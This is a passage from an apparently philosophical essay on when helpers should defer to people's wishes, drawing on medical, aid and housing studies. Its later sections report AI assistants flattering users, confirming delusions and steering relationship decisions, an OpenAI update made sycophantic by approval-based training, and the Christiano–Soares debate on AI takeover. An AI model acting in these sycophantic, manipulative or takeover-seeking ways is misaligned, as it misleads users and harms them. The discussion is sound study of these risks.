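Enforcement adds its own harms. As Dworkin points out, a state that punishes a motorcyclist for riding without a helmet harms him because he risked harming himself. Conly also dislikes punishing imprudence, so she would ban the manufacture of cigarettes but not punish smokers. *Against Paternalism* predicts that smugglers would then take over the trade, and that the police would eventually arrest smokers too, as happened with marijuana. Conly agrees that marijuana laws have done great damage for little benefit, but she attributes them to motives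 other than protecting users, first a false belief that the drug made users violent and later a feeling that drug-taking was decadent. She may be right about the history, but the legislators' motives don't lessen the harm to a man imprisoned for possession. A new law meant for people's own good could also attract supporters with other motives.

### How well do doctors know what patients want?

In the example of Ruth's painkillers, her doctor did better by overriding her only if his errors were smaller than hers. Doctors have one clear advantage in that they know more about what illness and treatment will do. Jane Weeks and colleagues (1998) asked 917 American adults with advanced lung or colon cancer to estimate their chances of living six months. The patients were much too hopeful, while their doctors' estimates were quite accurate. Patients who expected to live that long were more likely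 to favour treatment aimed at prolonging life over comfort care. Those who favoured life-prolonging treatment had more aggressive care, but they didn't live longer once the researchers had allowed for how ill they were.

The advantage isn't always so large. Nicholas Christakis and Elizabeth Lamont (2000) asked 343 doctors how long 468 patients would survive after referral to a hospice. Only a fifth of the predictions were roughly accurate. Most were too optimistic, and on average the doctors overestimated survival by a factor of about five. Predictions tended to be less accurate the longer a doctor had known the patient. Attachment seems to have distorted the doctors' judgement, so we should be cautious about assuming that the people who care most will judge most accurately.

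A doctor who wants to act on a patient's own values has to know what they are. In *Stop the silent misdiagnosis* (2012), Albert Mulley, Chris Trimble and Glyn Elwyn collected evidence that doctors often get this wrong. Doctors believed that 71% of patients with breast cancer would rate keeping the breast as a top priority, but only 7% did. They also thought that 96% of patients considering chemotherapy would give top priority to living as long as possible, but only 59% did. A patient may care about keeping her breast without making it a top priority, so the first pair of figures may exaggerate how badly doctors would judge a particular woman's wishes. But the errors are large enough that a surgeon who chose an operation to suit what he imagined she wanted could easily choose the wrong one.

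Mulley and his colleagues also recognize that patients may not know enough to choose well at first. They cite a study of men with enlarged prostates in which 40% fewer preferred surgery once they had learned about the risk to their sex lives. If doctors had simply followed the men's first answer, many would have had surgery they wouldn't have wanted had they known the risk. But overriding the men would have ignored how much sex mattered to each of them, which he knew better than his doctor. It is best for helpers to discuss both the risks and the person's priorities, and they can still defer to the person's decision afterward.

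### Do relatives know better?

Ruth's daughter has known her for fifty years, so she ought to predict Ruth's wishes better than a doctor would. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler combined 16 studies that tested such predictions. Researchers described imaginary medical situations to patients and asked which treatments they would want. They then asked a surrogate, meaning a relative or another person who might have to decide for the patient, to predict the answers. Across 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 19,526 paired responses, the surrogates were right 68% of the time.

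Getting about one answer in three wrong is a poor record on yes-or-no questions, where a coin toss would be right half the time. If 68% of patients wanted a particular treatment, someone who had never met them could match the surrogates' accuracy by always predicting yes. Surrogates did no better when the patient had chosen them for the job or had discussed their wishes with them beforehand.

Such predictions matter most for people who lack capacity, whose relatives may have nothing better to go on. If Ruth can speak for herself, her daughter can ask her. Her daughter could also misjudge Ruth's wishes without misjudging her welfare. She might wrongly guess that Ruth would accept the care home, but be right that she would be happier there. The review compared surrogates' answers with patients' answers, and nobody followed the patients to see which answer would have turned out better for them.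 The evidence therefore counts most against helpers like Conly's, who claim to serve people's own ends. A helper with an objective list can admit that he doesn't know what Ruth wants and still claim to know what is good for her, though he then needs other evidence that he is right.

### Cash, food and vouchers

The best way to find such evidence is to give some people the help they want, give similar people the help the helper thinks best, and see who does better. Doctors can't ethically do this with hip operations, but economists can do something like it with aid. Giving a poor family money lets them decide what they need most, while giving them food leaves that decision to the donor. Food aid overrides the family's wishes only mildly, since they can refuse the food or sell it, but donors often choose it because they worry that people might spend cash badly.

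Melissa Hidrobo, John Hoddinott and colleagues (2014), in *Cash, food, or vouchers?*, studied a World Food Programme scheme for poor Ecuadorians and Colombian refugees in northern Ecuador. They surveyed more than 2,300 households. A lottery determined whether each household received cash, food, vouchers for approved foods at local supermarkets, or, in the comparison group, nothing. Each kind of help was worth $40 a month for six months, and recipients had to attend nutrition training.

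All three kinds of help improved the quantity and quality of what people ate. Food raised calorie intake most, and vouchers most improved the variety of people's diets. So directing what people could have did get them to eat more of what the donors wanted. But delivering $40 of food cost about $11, compared with about $3 for cash, so for the same budget the programme could have given cash to about a fifth more families. In a later paper, Hidrobo, Amber Peterman and Lori Heise (2016) found that the scheme also reduced violence by women's partners, and that the effect didn't depend on the kind of help.

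Jesse Cunha (2014) reported a similar trial in about 200 poor Mexican villages, where the government gave some families a basket of ten foods and others cash. Women and children who got the basket had slightly more of some nutrients, but this made no meaningful difference to their health. David Evans and Anna Popova (2017) reviewed 19 studies of cash transfers and found no overall increase in spending on alcohol and tobacco, so fears that recipients will spend the money on drink also seem mistaken on average.

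These results show that choice did no worse, but not that it prevented harm. If the Mexican children were equally healthy either way, cash didn't save them from any harm the food basket would have caused. The lack of a significant difference also doesn't rule out a real one, especially for a small group of families who managed money badly. The strongest support for the comparative version is the lower cost of cash in Ecuador. A donor who insists on choosing people's food has less money left to help others, who are harmed if they go hungry.

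Sometimes each approach prevents a different harm. *Cash or Condition?* (Sarah Baird, Craig McIntosh and Berk Özler, 2011) reports a trial with adolescent girls in Malawi. Some families received money only if the girl attended school, and others received it with no conditions. After two years, unconditional money had reduced dropouts only 43% as much as conditional money had, and the girls with conditions did better in a test of English reading. But girls with unconditional money were much less likely to become pregnant or marry as teenagers. That difference came entirely from girls who had left school. Those in the unconditional group kept their payments, while those in the conditional group lost theirs just when they may have needed them most. A helper who cared only about schooling would choose the condition, which would be worse for the most vulnerable girls.

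Craig McIntosh and Andrew Zeitlin (2024) compared a child-nutrition programme in Rwanda with giving families the cost of the programme in cash. Neither improved the main measures of children's health within a year, though the cash let families consume more. When the researchers gave other families about four times as much cash, children's diets and growth improved modestly. In that trial, the amount of help seems to have mattered more to the children than who decided how to use it.

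### Recent results from cash transfers

In Kenya, the charity GiveDirectly gave one-off payments of about $1,000 to more than 10,500 poor households, in villages that researchers had chosen at random. Michael Walker and colleagues (2025) later collected data on more than 100,000 births for *Can Cash Transfers Save Lives?* and found that 48% fewer babies died before their first birthday in households that received the money, although nobody had told these families how to prevent such deaths. The benefit was concentrated among babies born around the time of the payment, when mothers could afford to give birth in hospital and do less hard physical work late in pregnancy. But the comparison was with families who got nothing, so we don't know whether vouchers for hospital care would have saved as many babies, or more.

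Results in the United States have been more disappointing. From 2020, the research group OpenResearch gave 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, and gave 2,000 others $50 a month. Eva Vivalt and colleagues (2024) found that people who received the larger payments worked one to two hours a week less, and so earned less. Sarah Miller and colleagues (2024) found that these people's mental health improved in the first year but the improvement soon faded, and their physical health didn't improve. Whether working less left anyone worse off depends partly on the theory of welfare. They spent most of the extra time on leisure, which a desire theorist could count as a benefit if that was what they wanted.

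Another trial, Baby's First Years, gave 1,000 low-income mothers either $333 or $20 a month, starting soon after they gave birth. When the children were four, Kimberly Noble and colleagues (2025) found no significant differences between the groups in the children's language, behaviour, ability to plan and control themselves, or brain activity. In Denver, a programme gave some homeless people $1,000 a month and others $50. After ten months, many people in both groups had found housing, but the larger payments had made little difference.

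None of these American trials found that people used the money to wreck their lives, which is some evidence against the paternalist's fear that they would. But the trials don't show that people's own choices made them as well off as they could have been, since a good nursery place might have done more for the four-year-olds than the money did. A helper could overrate deference by comparing it only with doing nothing, or underrate it by comparing it with an ideal intervention that nobody has tested.

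### Housing without conditions

Homelessness programmes provide a closer comparison, because many of them used to make people stop drinking or accept psychiatric treatment before they could have a permanent home. The reasoning was paternalistic in Conly's sense, since nearly everyone wants a home and addiction makes one hard to keep. Housing First instead gives people an ordinary flat straight away and lets them refuse treatment without losing it.

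In 2009, Canada began At Home/Chez Soi, a trial of this approach with 2,148 homeless people with mental illness in five cities. Researchers randomly assigned them to Housing First or to existing services. People in the Housing First group received regular support and help with the rent. They didn't have to be sober or take medication, but they had to contribute up to 30% of their income and see a staff member every week.

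The effect on housing was large. Tim Aubry and colleagues (2016) found that among the 950 people with the greatest needs, those in Housing First spent 71% of their time in stable housing over two years, compared with 29% for the others. The Housing First group also improved more in quality of life and ability to manage daily life, though these differences were much smaller. Vicky Stergiopoulos and colleagues (2015) followed the 1,198 people with moderate needs. Across four cities, the Housing First groups were stably housed 63% to 77% of the time, and the comparison groups 30% to 39%. But the groups did not differ significantly on a general measure of health-related quality of life. Across the whole trial, psychiatric symptoms and problems with drink and drugs improved about equally in both groups.

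Housing First prevented a great deal of homelessness, but we can't credit all of that to letting people choose. Its participants also got money for rent and a dedicated team, which the comparison group often lacked. Many people in the comparison group were on a waiting list, so no one was overriding their wishes.

Sam Tsemberis and colleagues (2004) ran a more direct test in New York with 225 homeless people who had severe mental illness. One group got flats without conditions, while the other entered programmes that required treatment and sobriety first. After two years, the people given unconditional flats had spent far more time housed and felt they had more choice. They used less addiction treatment, yet they didn't drink more, take more drugs or have worse psychiatric symptoms. In this trial, letting people refuse treatment seems to have prevented harm, since the conditions kept many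 people out of a home without making them healthier.

But the New York programmes could only withhold a flat until someone accepted treatment, so the trial doesn't show what would have happened if staff had been able to compel treatment. Its results are also averages, and a man who is drinking himself to death may count as a success because he keeps his flat for two years, then die in the third. Nobody in either group was able to identify such men in advance and compare what happened to them with and without compulsion.

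## Does a person's approval show that the help did no harm?

A man who keeps his flat for two years while he drinks himself to death may say he is delighted with the housing programme. The argument from correction doesn't cover him, because he has no complaint. It doesn't cover Ruth's sleeping tablets either, because she likes both the tablets and the doctor who prescribes them. If people often approve of help that harms them, a helper who waits for complaints may not hear any.

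Approval is evidence that help did no harm only if people approve of harmful help less often than harmless help. Suppose, using invented figures, that one piece of help in ten does harm, and that recipients approve of 90% of the harmless help and 60% of the harmful help. Of every 1,000 pieces of help, they would approve of 870, including 60 harmful ones, so learning that a recipient approves would reduce the estimated chance of harm from 10% to about 7%. If they approved of 95% of the harmful help instead, they would approve of 905 pieces, including 95 harmful ones. The chance that approved help was harmful would then be about 10.5%, so approval would be very slight evidence of harm.

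### Satisfied patients

American health plans survey patients about their doctors, and some use the scores to help set doctors' pay. In *The Cost of Satisfaction*, Fenton, Jerant and colleagues (2012) examined whether satisfied patients do better, using a national survey of 51,946 adults who had seen a doctor or visited a clinic in the past year. Patients reported how often their doctors had listened carefully, explained things clearly, shown respect and spent enough time with them. They also rated their care from 0 to 10. The researchers divided patients into four groups by satisfaction and compared their use of health care the following year. For 36,428 patients, they also checked death records over an average of 3.9 years.

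The most satisfied patients cost 8.8% more to treat than the least satisfied and were more likely to be admitted to hospital. At any given time, they were also dying at a 26% higher rate (hazard ratio 1.26, 95% confidence interval 1.05 to 1.53), after adjusting for age, income, insurance, smoking, illness and earlier use of health care. The true increase could plausibly be as small as 5% or as large as 53%.

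Fenton and colleagues suggest how satisfaction and death might be connected. Patients often ask for tests and drugs that would do them little good, and doctors often agree, which makes the patients more satisfied. The unnecessary treatment then injures some patients. If this explains the result, doctors have been harming some of their patients by giving them what they ask for.

Illness could also explain the result, because very sick people may depend more on their doctors, feel more grateful to them and die sooner, even if their care is excellent. To test this, Fenton and colleagues repeated the analysis without the sickest patients, as measured by self-rated health and number of chronic diseases. The hazard ratio rose to 1.44, which is some evidence against the illness explanation. But counting someone's diseases doesn't show how advanced they are. Hays, a health researcher who has criticised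 the study, lists unmeasured severity of illness among his concerns and also thinks the effect is implausibly large. If pleasing patients caused the extra deaths, we might also expect the death rate to rise more steadily with satisfaction, but the two middle groups had hazard ratios of only 1.08 and 1.02.

Xu, Buta and colleagues, including Hays, reanalysed data from the same survey and separated deaths that good medical care might have prevented from deaths that it probably couldn't have. Satisfaction was associated only with the deaths that care probably couldn't have prevented. We would expect the reverse if satisfied patients were dying of bad care, though deaths from unnecessary treatment might not all be classed as preventable. The test was also weak, since only 21% of the 1,287 deaths, or about 270, were potentially preventable. Hays adds that more than half of the most satisfied patients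 reported worse experiences a year later, so a single score is a poor guide to the care someone received over several years.

But Anhang Price, Elliott and colleagues (2014) reviewed the research in *Examining the Role of Patient Experience Surveys in Measuring Health Care Quality* and reported that better patient experiences tend to go with better clinical outcomes and less use of health care. Fenton's study therefore doesn't establish that satisfying patients harms them.

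It also tells us little about deference, because nobody asked these patients whether their doctors had done what they wanted. A doctor could score well by patiently explaining why he wouldn't prescribe antibiotics, and Fenton and colleagues cite evidence that patients can stay satisfied when doctors turn down their requests but take their concerns seriously. They also mention an earlier finding, more relevant to the argument from correction, that satisfaction among vulnerable older patients was not associated with the technical quality of their care. Ruth can't easily tell whether her doctor has chosen the right drug, even though she can tell whether he listens to her.

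### Conversations with Claude

AI assistants provide a much larger record of people asking for help and then rating it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, where the public can talk to Anthropic's AI model, Claude. Two of the four authors, including the lead author, work at Anthropic, so the company was helping to judge its own product. The analysis also used Anthropic's models, although the researchers published their rating instructions so that others could apply them elsewhere.

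In one paper, talking to an assistant "disempowers" someone if it leads them to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't authentically their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values. (This differs from the formal measure of empowerment, which concerns how much a person's actions can affect what happens.) The paper's example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince her that the forest is worthless scrub when endangered species live there. It might pressure her into putting jobs first when she cares more about wildlife. Or she might be clear about her own views but let the assistant write her letter to the planners, and the letter might misstate her position.

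The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what someone valued or did next, so they mainly measured the potential for these changes rather than confirmed harm. They rated the potential for false beliefs as severe if, for instance, Claude confirmed a delusion about a government plot. The potential for inauthentic judgements was severe if the user systematically handed moral questions to Claude, and the potential for actions out of line with the user's values was severe if the user handed over many decisions in different parts of life.

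Severe cases were rare. Anthropic estimates about one in 1,300 conversations for false beliefs, one in 2,100 for value judgements and one in 6,000 for actions. Rates were much higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, where about 8% had at least moderate potential in at least one of these categories. These figures are approximate because Claude Opus 4.5 rated each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

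The researchers also looked for signs that the potential had been realised, such as regret or actions based on a false belief. They found signs that beliefs had actually been distorted in 0.048% of conversations (roughly 720) and that actions had been in 0.018% (roughly 270). That is about one in ten of the 7,200 or so conversations with moderate or severe potential for false beliefs, and about one in fifty of the 13,172 with the same level of potential for distorted actions. The true proportions could be higher, since someone who regrets taking Claude's advice may never return to say so.

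Some of these users sent messages that Claude had drafted to partners or relatives and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Others came to believe elaborate conspiracy theories, and some lost money or ended relationships because of them. Most of this second group expressed no regret.

Usually, nobody had pushed these users into anything. They asked Claude whether they were in the wrong, what to do, or what to write, and mostly accepted the answer. They wanted Claude's judgement in place of their own, like a patient who tells her doctor "you decide", so following their wishes meant deciding for them.

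### How users rated these conversations

Sharma and colleagues studied approval in a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations, from late 2024 to late 2025, that users had marked with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a thumbs up more often than the average conversation in the sample. This was true of all three kinds of potential and consistent across topics.

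Where there were signs that the potential had been realised, the ratings differed. Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still approved more often than average. Those who had made judgements or taken actions out of line with their own values approved much less often. (The researchers found no such judgements in the main sample, but they did in this one.)

We can't tell from the low ratings how often people notice that they have acted against their values, so the ratings support the argument from correction for actions less than they first appear to. The researchers often identified such cases by the user's regret, and people who express regret naturally tend to give a thumbs down. Users who never realised that they had acted against their values are probably missing from the group.

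People who rate conversations may not be typical users, and they rate the whole conversation rather than a particular answer. Someone who talks about her troubles for two hours may be grateful for the company and give a thumbs up despite the advice. We also don't know how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. Still, if users generally disliked the features that worried the researchers, the ratings should have been lower. For conversations like these, a thumbs up gives little reassurance and may even be a mild warning.

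### When developers learn from approval

Ratings matter more when a developer uses them to train an assistant, because a habit that users like can spread to every conversation. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic, so that it flattered and agreed with people too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

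OpenAI had added a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. Before the release, some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the small number of users who had tried it seemed to like it, and the company relied on their reaction. It finished releasing the update on 25 April, changed the model's instructions two days later, and began restoring the previous version on 28 April. In an earlier statement, quoted on the programmer Willison's blog (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

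The episode also offers some support for correction. Users' feedback after the release helped alert OpenAI to the problem, and the company could reverse the change within days because it had kept the old version. But if ChatGPT's encouragement led someone to quit a job that weekend, they couldn't reverse that as easily.

Training on approval doesn't always make an assistant worse in this way. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which developers use in training to predict the answers people will prefer. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies, generated 32 answers to each, and had the model choose among them. Its choices were about as disempowering as answers picked at random. The model had been trained to favour honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which may have offset users' liking for agreement, but it didn't reliably steer away from disempowering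 answers.

People who seek agreement may already be more certain of themselves, so none of this proves that agreeable answers change people. The best experimental evidence that they do comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, which Myra Cheng and colleagues first released in 2025 and published in *Science* in 2026. In one experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic version of an AI model or one that was readier to disagree. Those who talked to the sycophantic version became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers more highly and were more willing to use it again.

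The experiment measured what people intended after one conversation, not whether they lost a friend. Some of them may have been in the right and better off not apologising, but there should have been about as many such people in both groups. The sycophantic version made its users more certain without giving them better reasons to be. If Ruth's daughter asked the sycophantic version about a quarrel with her mother, she might be pleased with the advice and less likely to ring Ruth.

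### What developers' rules say

Both companies have published rules for how their assistants should treat users' autonomy and wellbeing. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, tells it to respect people's right to make decisions that are theirs to make. Claude may voice concerns about what someone wants, but should generally go along with it. The constitution also tells Claude to care about users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, and to avoid flattering them or encouraging unhealthy dependence. If someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only themselves, Claude should weigh their welfare against their autonomy and usually favour autonomy.

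OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on specific instructions. It tells the assistant not to be sycophantic and not to steer users towards its own agenda. If a request seems to conflict with the user's broader goals, the assistant should point this out briefly, then drop the subject and respect the user's decision. In October 2025, OpenAI added an instruction to support people's ties to the real world and extended the guidance on self-harm to signs of delusion and mania, where the assistant should acknowledge feelings without endorsing false beliefs.

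Suppose a healthy man wants a training plan for swimming alone in the sea in winter. Under either document, the assistant would probably warn him about the cold and then help. The documents differ mainly in how the assistant would decide. Claude would weigh the man's welfare, so it might decline to help with a sufficiently reckless plan. OpenAI's assistant would check whether the plan conflicted with his own goals, unless another rule applied, such as those on self-harm. Claude's approach gives it more discretion to protect people but also more opportunity to misjudge them. Both documents reject momentary approval as a guide, but they describe how the companies want their assistants to behave, not how the assistants actually behave. For example, the Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released a sycophantic update in April 2025.

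### Can deference survive without approval?

A defender of deference can reply that these findings count only against following people's momentary approval. Ruth's doctor can let her decide where to live without agreeing that her stairs are safe. If a woman asks an assistant whether her colleagues are plotting against her, her authority over her own life doesn't make it true, and she presumably asks because she wants to know. Sharma and colleagues found that flattering agreement was the most common way Claude risked distorting people's beliefs. An honest helper could avoid most of that and still leave every decision to the user.

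The defender can also point out that the study mostly judges harm by users' own values. Sharma and colleagues reject the idea of training assistants to hold predetermined good values, and warn that a well-meaning AI may disempower users by substituting its judgement for theirs. They don't consider handing a decision to someone else harmful in itself. In some of the conversations that worried them most, Claude declared a user's partner "toxic" and told the user to leave. These conversations are also a problem for anyone who wants helpers to rely more on their own view of people's welfare.

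This reply mostly succeeds against the evidence on false beliefs but is weaker against the evidence on actions. Suppose Martin asks an assistant to write to his estranged brother for him, sends the message unchanged, and regrets sending it because it doesn't sound like him. The assistant did what he asked, but he is worse off by his own values. It could first have asked what he wanted his brother to know, which would have taken him a minute to answer and overridden none of his choices. But if he had answered "just write it", a helper who deferred to him would have written the message.

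A helper who refused would be guessing that Martin will regret the message. In the Claude.ai figures, only about one in fifty people who handed over decisions in this way showed signs of having acted against their values. Even if the true rate were five times as high, refusing everyone would frustrate nine people for each one it protected. This favours deference on the comparative version of the sufficiency claim, unless the harm to that one person is much greater than the inconvenience to the other nine. The all-harm version still fails, and the grave-harm version may fail too where someone loses a brother for good.

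The people who stay pleased are harder for the defender to deal with. Martin's regret at least gives a helper something to learn from. But if an assistant persuades a man that a dead relative is alive and stalking him, he may thank it for years. Waiting for his considered verdict won't help if the false belief shapes that verdict too. Most of the Maudsley patients who regained capacity approved of what doctors had done, and their recovery was a reason to trust their approval. This man hasn't recovered, so his approval lacks that support.

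Helpers who defer to people's wishes therefore need ways to detect harm that don't depend on those people's approval. Ruth's doctor can compare how often she fell before and after she started the tablets, and tell her the result. If she still wants the tablets, he will at least know that she had this information when she chose.

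## Must a helper work out what people would want on reflection?

Ruth's doctor has told her how often she fell before and after she started the sleeping tablets. A more ambitious doctor would try to work out what she would want if she knew every relevant fact, could vividly imagine each option, and had as long as she liked to think. If he succeeded, he wouldn't have to rely on her present approval, which may be mistaken, or on his own idea of what is good for her. He would be aiming at full value specification, a complete account of what someone values, given either as a list or through a procedure like this one. If a helper needs such an account to avoid harm, deference isn't enough, because a helper who defers follows what Ruth actually wants.

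### Ideal advisers

Philosophers developed this idea as a theory of welfare. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, starts from cases where learning a fact clearly improves someone's desires. A thirsty man no longer wants the drink in front of him once he learns it is poison. If some information improves our desires, the desires we would have with full information might show what is good for us.

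The best-known version comes from Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986). Railton imagines giving an actual person, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination and complete knowledge of his own body, mind, history and circumstances. He calls the result A+. On his account, what is good for A is what A+ would want A to want if A+ were about to return to A's position, not what A+ wants for himself.

This detour is necessary because A+ and A are in different situations. Ruth+ already knows everything, so she has no use for a second opinion about her hip, but the real Ruth may badly need one. The blog post *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) explains that Railton designed his account to avoid this kind of mistake. Suppose an uneducated labourer would love mathematics if he were fully informed. It would still be silly to give him a book of theorems. Railton's wording lets his informed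 self recommend something that suits the labourer as he is.

The philosopher Connie Rosati doubts that this is enough. She describes the ideal behind such theories as a "birds-eye point of view" over all the lives a person might lead. One of her objections in Rosati (1995), *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, is that someone with this view might not care about what the actual person cares about. Norlin (1995), reviewing her paper, gives the example of a man who bluntly tells his friends their faults. His adviser has to feel empathy to understand how much this hurts them, but if the man has none, he may be unmoved by what an empathetic version of him would want. Norlin compares him to someone who hates chocolate and has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would want him to.

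*Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* states the intuition behind this objection: the standards for judging someone's life must not be completely alien to her own ends. This matters to helpers in cases like that of Doris, who refused a new hip because she didn't want a fuss. Her adviser would know what it is like to walk without pain and to live among people who don't call her selfish, and would probably want Doris to have the operation. But if the surgeon told Doris this, she could reply that she isn't that woman. Even if the adviser is right about Doris's welfare, that doesn't give her the authority to consent for Doris.

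Rosati's other objection is that no single adviser could appreciate all of a person's possible lives. Choosing between a life of close attention to other people and one of cheerful insensitivity changes our tastes, unlike choosing between two flavours of ice cream. A normal person must already be a certain sort of person to appreciate either life fully. An adviser who could appreciate both would be so changeable that she would have no character of her own on which to base a preference.

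Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, also argues that the approach is unworkable. If some lives can be judged only by living them, the adviser has to experience each one. She can't live them in turn, because forty years as a nun would change what it was like to be a gambler afterwards. She could instead forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end, but it isn't clear that somebody with all those memories would still judge as Ruth would. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's further point that the limits the theory removes help shape how we value things. For example, Ruth may treasure her long marriage partly because she has only one life.

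Sobel also suggests that the adviser might see the actual person's narrow life as we would see our own future after severe brain damage, and conclude that the person would be better off dead. Railton's wording helps a little, since the adviser must consider what to want if she were really in that person's position. But a helper who killed Ruth on such advice, while she begged him to stop, would do what the as-bad-as-death version of the sufficiency claim rules out.

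Philosophers are still arguing about Railton's account, and Zhuang (2025) presents a further objection in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*. Norlin thinks Rosati shows that the idea of an ideal adviser is vexing, but not that such an adviser is impossible. He also points out that the objections apply only to *full* information. If we instead imagine an adviser who knows as much as Ruth is capable of knowing, the adviser is still recognisably Ruth. Her doctor was trying to bring her roughly to that position when he showed her the record of her falls. He can do this by talking to her, and she can then decide for herself.

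A doctor who tried to consult the fully informed Ruth would have to imagine her, and this imagined Ruth would often agree with the doctor. Relatives predict patients' actual wishes correctly only about two times in three, and nobody can check a prediction about what a patient would want if she had lived a hundred lives.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

A much more capable helper might do better. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a superintelligent AI, if people ever build one, should first try to work out what humanity would want on reflection. In his example, a man called Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Someone who knows this and hands him box A has done what he asked but hasn't helped him. Yudkowsky calls what Fred wants in this deeper sense his *volition*,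 and working it out *extrapolation*.

Most extrapolation is harder than this. Yudkowsky asks what we would want if we knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people we wish we were, and had "grown up farther together". He would give weight to a wish only if many people would share it under those conditions and few would strongly oppose it. A strong, settled wish held by 10% of people might still outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%.

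He describes three ways extrapolation can go wrong. *Spread* is uncertainty about what someone would want. *Muddle* is inconsistency, as when Ruth would resent the exercises if her carer insisted on them and complain of neglect if she didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the actual person. If Ruth hears that her neighbour has moved away and immediately changes her plans, the distance is short. Doris might need years of conversation before the operation seemed obviously right to her, so the distance is medium. When the distance is long, the person would find the result incomprehensible.

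Why not simply give the helper a good list of values? Yudkowsky replies that human beings have hundreds of drives, and a helper with ten of them on his list would ignore the rest. He mentions the story *With Folded Hands*, in which robots protect people from all pain and danger and take away their liberty. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, imagines an AI that has every human value except a liking for novelty. It might make everyone repeat the same best day for ever. (The page treats this only as a thought experiment.)

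But this example also shows that deference can work without a complete list. People would be complaining by the second week, and a helper who had to act on complaints would change the day even if he didn't know that people value novelty. The imagined AI can keep repeating the day only because it has shut people out of its decisions. A missing item on the list is therefore much more dangerous when the recipients have no power to object.

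Yudkowsky doesn't recommend that ordinary helpers extrapolate what people would want. He thinks people are too bad at it and too fond of interfering in other people's lives to help them, so a friend should go no further than Fred would readily agree to. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". Even Yudkowsky's imagined AI should be slower to impose something on us for reasons we can't understand than to stop something we would predictably regret. If our distant future selves would adore cheesecake for reasons we can't understand now, the AI shouldn't fill our lives with it, though it might stop us from destroying all the cheesecake we have.

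Yudkowsky makes an exception to deference when someone is about to use a vast power they don't understand. Suppose a genie warns Fred that his wish is dangerous, Fred tells it to stop answering back, and the genie grants the wish, killing him. Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between this and shooting Fred. A doctor faces a smaller version of this problem whenever a patient with decision-making capacity insists on something lethal.

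### What Christiano and Soares disagreed about

In the 2023 exchange behind the as-bad-as-death version, Christiano and Soares argued about whether a helper must work out what people would want on reflection to avoid disaster. They began with whether a powerful AI would care about humans at all. Christiano objected to confident claims that it would care so little that it would kill everyone for their atoms. He still thought that an AI takeover would have about a 50% chance of killing billions of people. But he observed that human beings care at least slightly about weak creatures getting what they want, and he saw no good reason to be almost certain that AI systems wouldn't.

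Soares accepted that if an AI spent even a trillionth of its resources on satisfying existing people's preferences in precisely the right way, they might well have an enjoyable future. But he objected that "satisfying preferences" can mean many things. An AI might grant everyone's wishes, in which case only the most careful people would survive what they wished for. He also asked what it should do with a baby, who has preferences but hasn't expressed any about growing up. He thought that following people's extrapolated volition, or what they would want on reflection, was one narrow target among these possibilities, and he doubted that humans aim at it. He guessed that if we met a young alien civilisation, we would rather teach it the meaning of friendship than give it what it wanted.

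Christiano replied that ordinary people don't help this way, and that they try something else if the creatures really dislike the help. He thought a few utilitarians might "help" people in a way that most of the recipients considered as bad as murder, but that nearly everyone else would consult the recipients and learn that they objected.

Soares answered that he was imagining creatures who don't object. Their preferences aren't very consistent, and they agree to each step but end up somewhere they would have rejected if someone had extrapolated their volition at the beginning. The argument from correction doesn't apply to them, because nobody checks or complains.

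Christiano replied that he was asking only about outcomes as bad as death, not about whether the helper would find the best future for the creatures. He assumed the creatures could communicate clearly and had preferences about as coherent as ours, however strange. People who try to respect others' preferences usually rely on ideas such as autonomy and self-determination, and he didn't think they had to work out others' extrapolated volition "in order to avoid killing everyone".

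Soares was still worried about giving people power before wisdom. He said many teenagers have foolish philosophies, and some would commit themselves to these permanently if they could. He thought human helpers would find it hard to give aliens power and wisdom in the right order without some extrapolation. But the discussion moved him somewhat towards thinking that an AI might keep people alive and warp them instead of killing them.

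One dispute is about whether a future AI would care about people even a little, and the other is about whether a helper who does care needs to work out what they would want on reflection. Someone can agree with Soares that AI systems probably won't care about us and still agree with Christiano that a helper who sincerely respects our autonomy wouldn't destroy us. Ruth's doctor already cares about her, so only the second dispute applies to him.

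On that second question, Christiano and Soares were partly using different standards. Soares asked whether the creatures would end up where their extrapolated volition would have sent them, while Christiano asked whether they would end up somewhere as bad as death. A helper could fall far short of Soares's standard and still meet Christiano's. This supports the claim that deference avoids outcomes as bad as death, but not the claim that it avoids all harm. It also leaves open who judges the result if the creatures' own standards change along the way.

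### Would the concern last?

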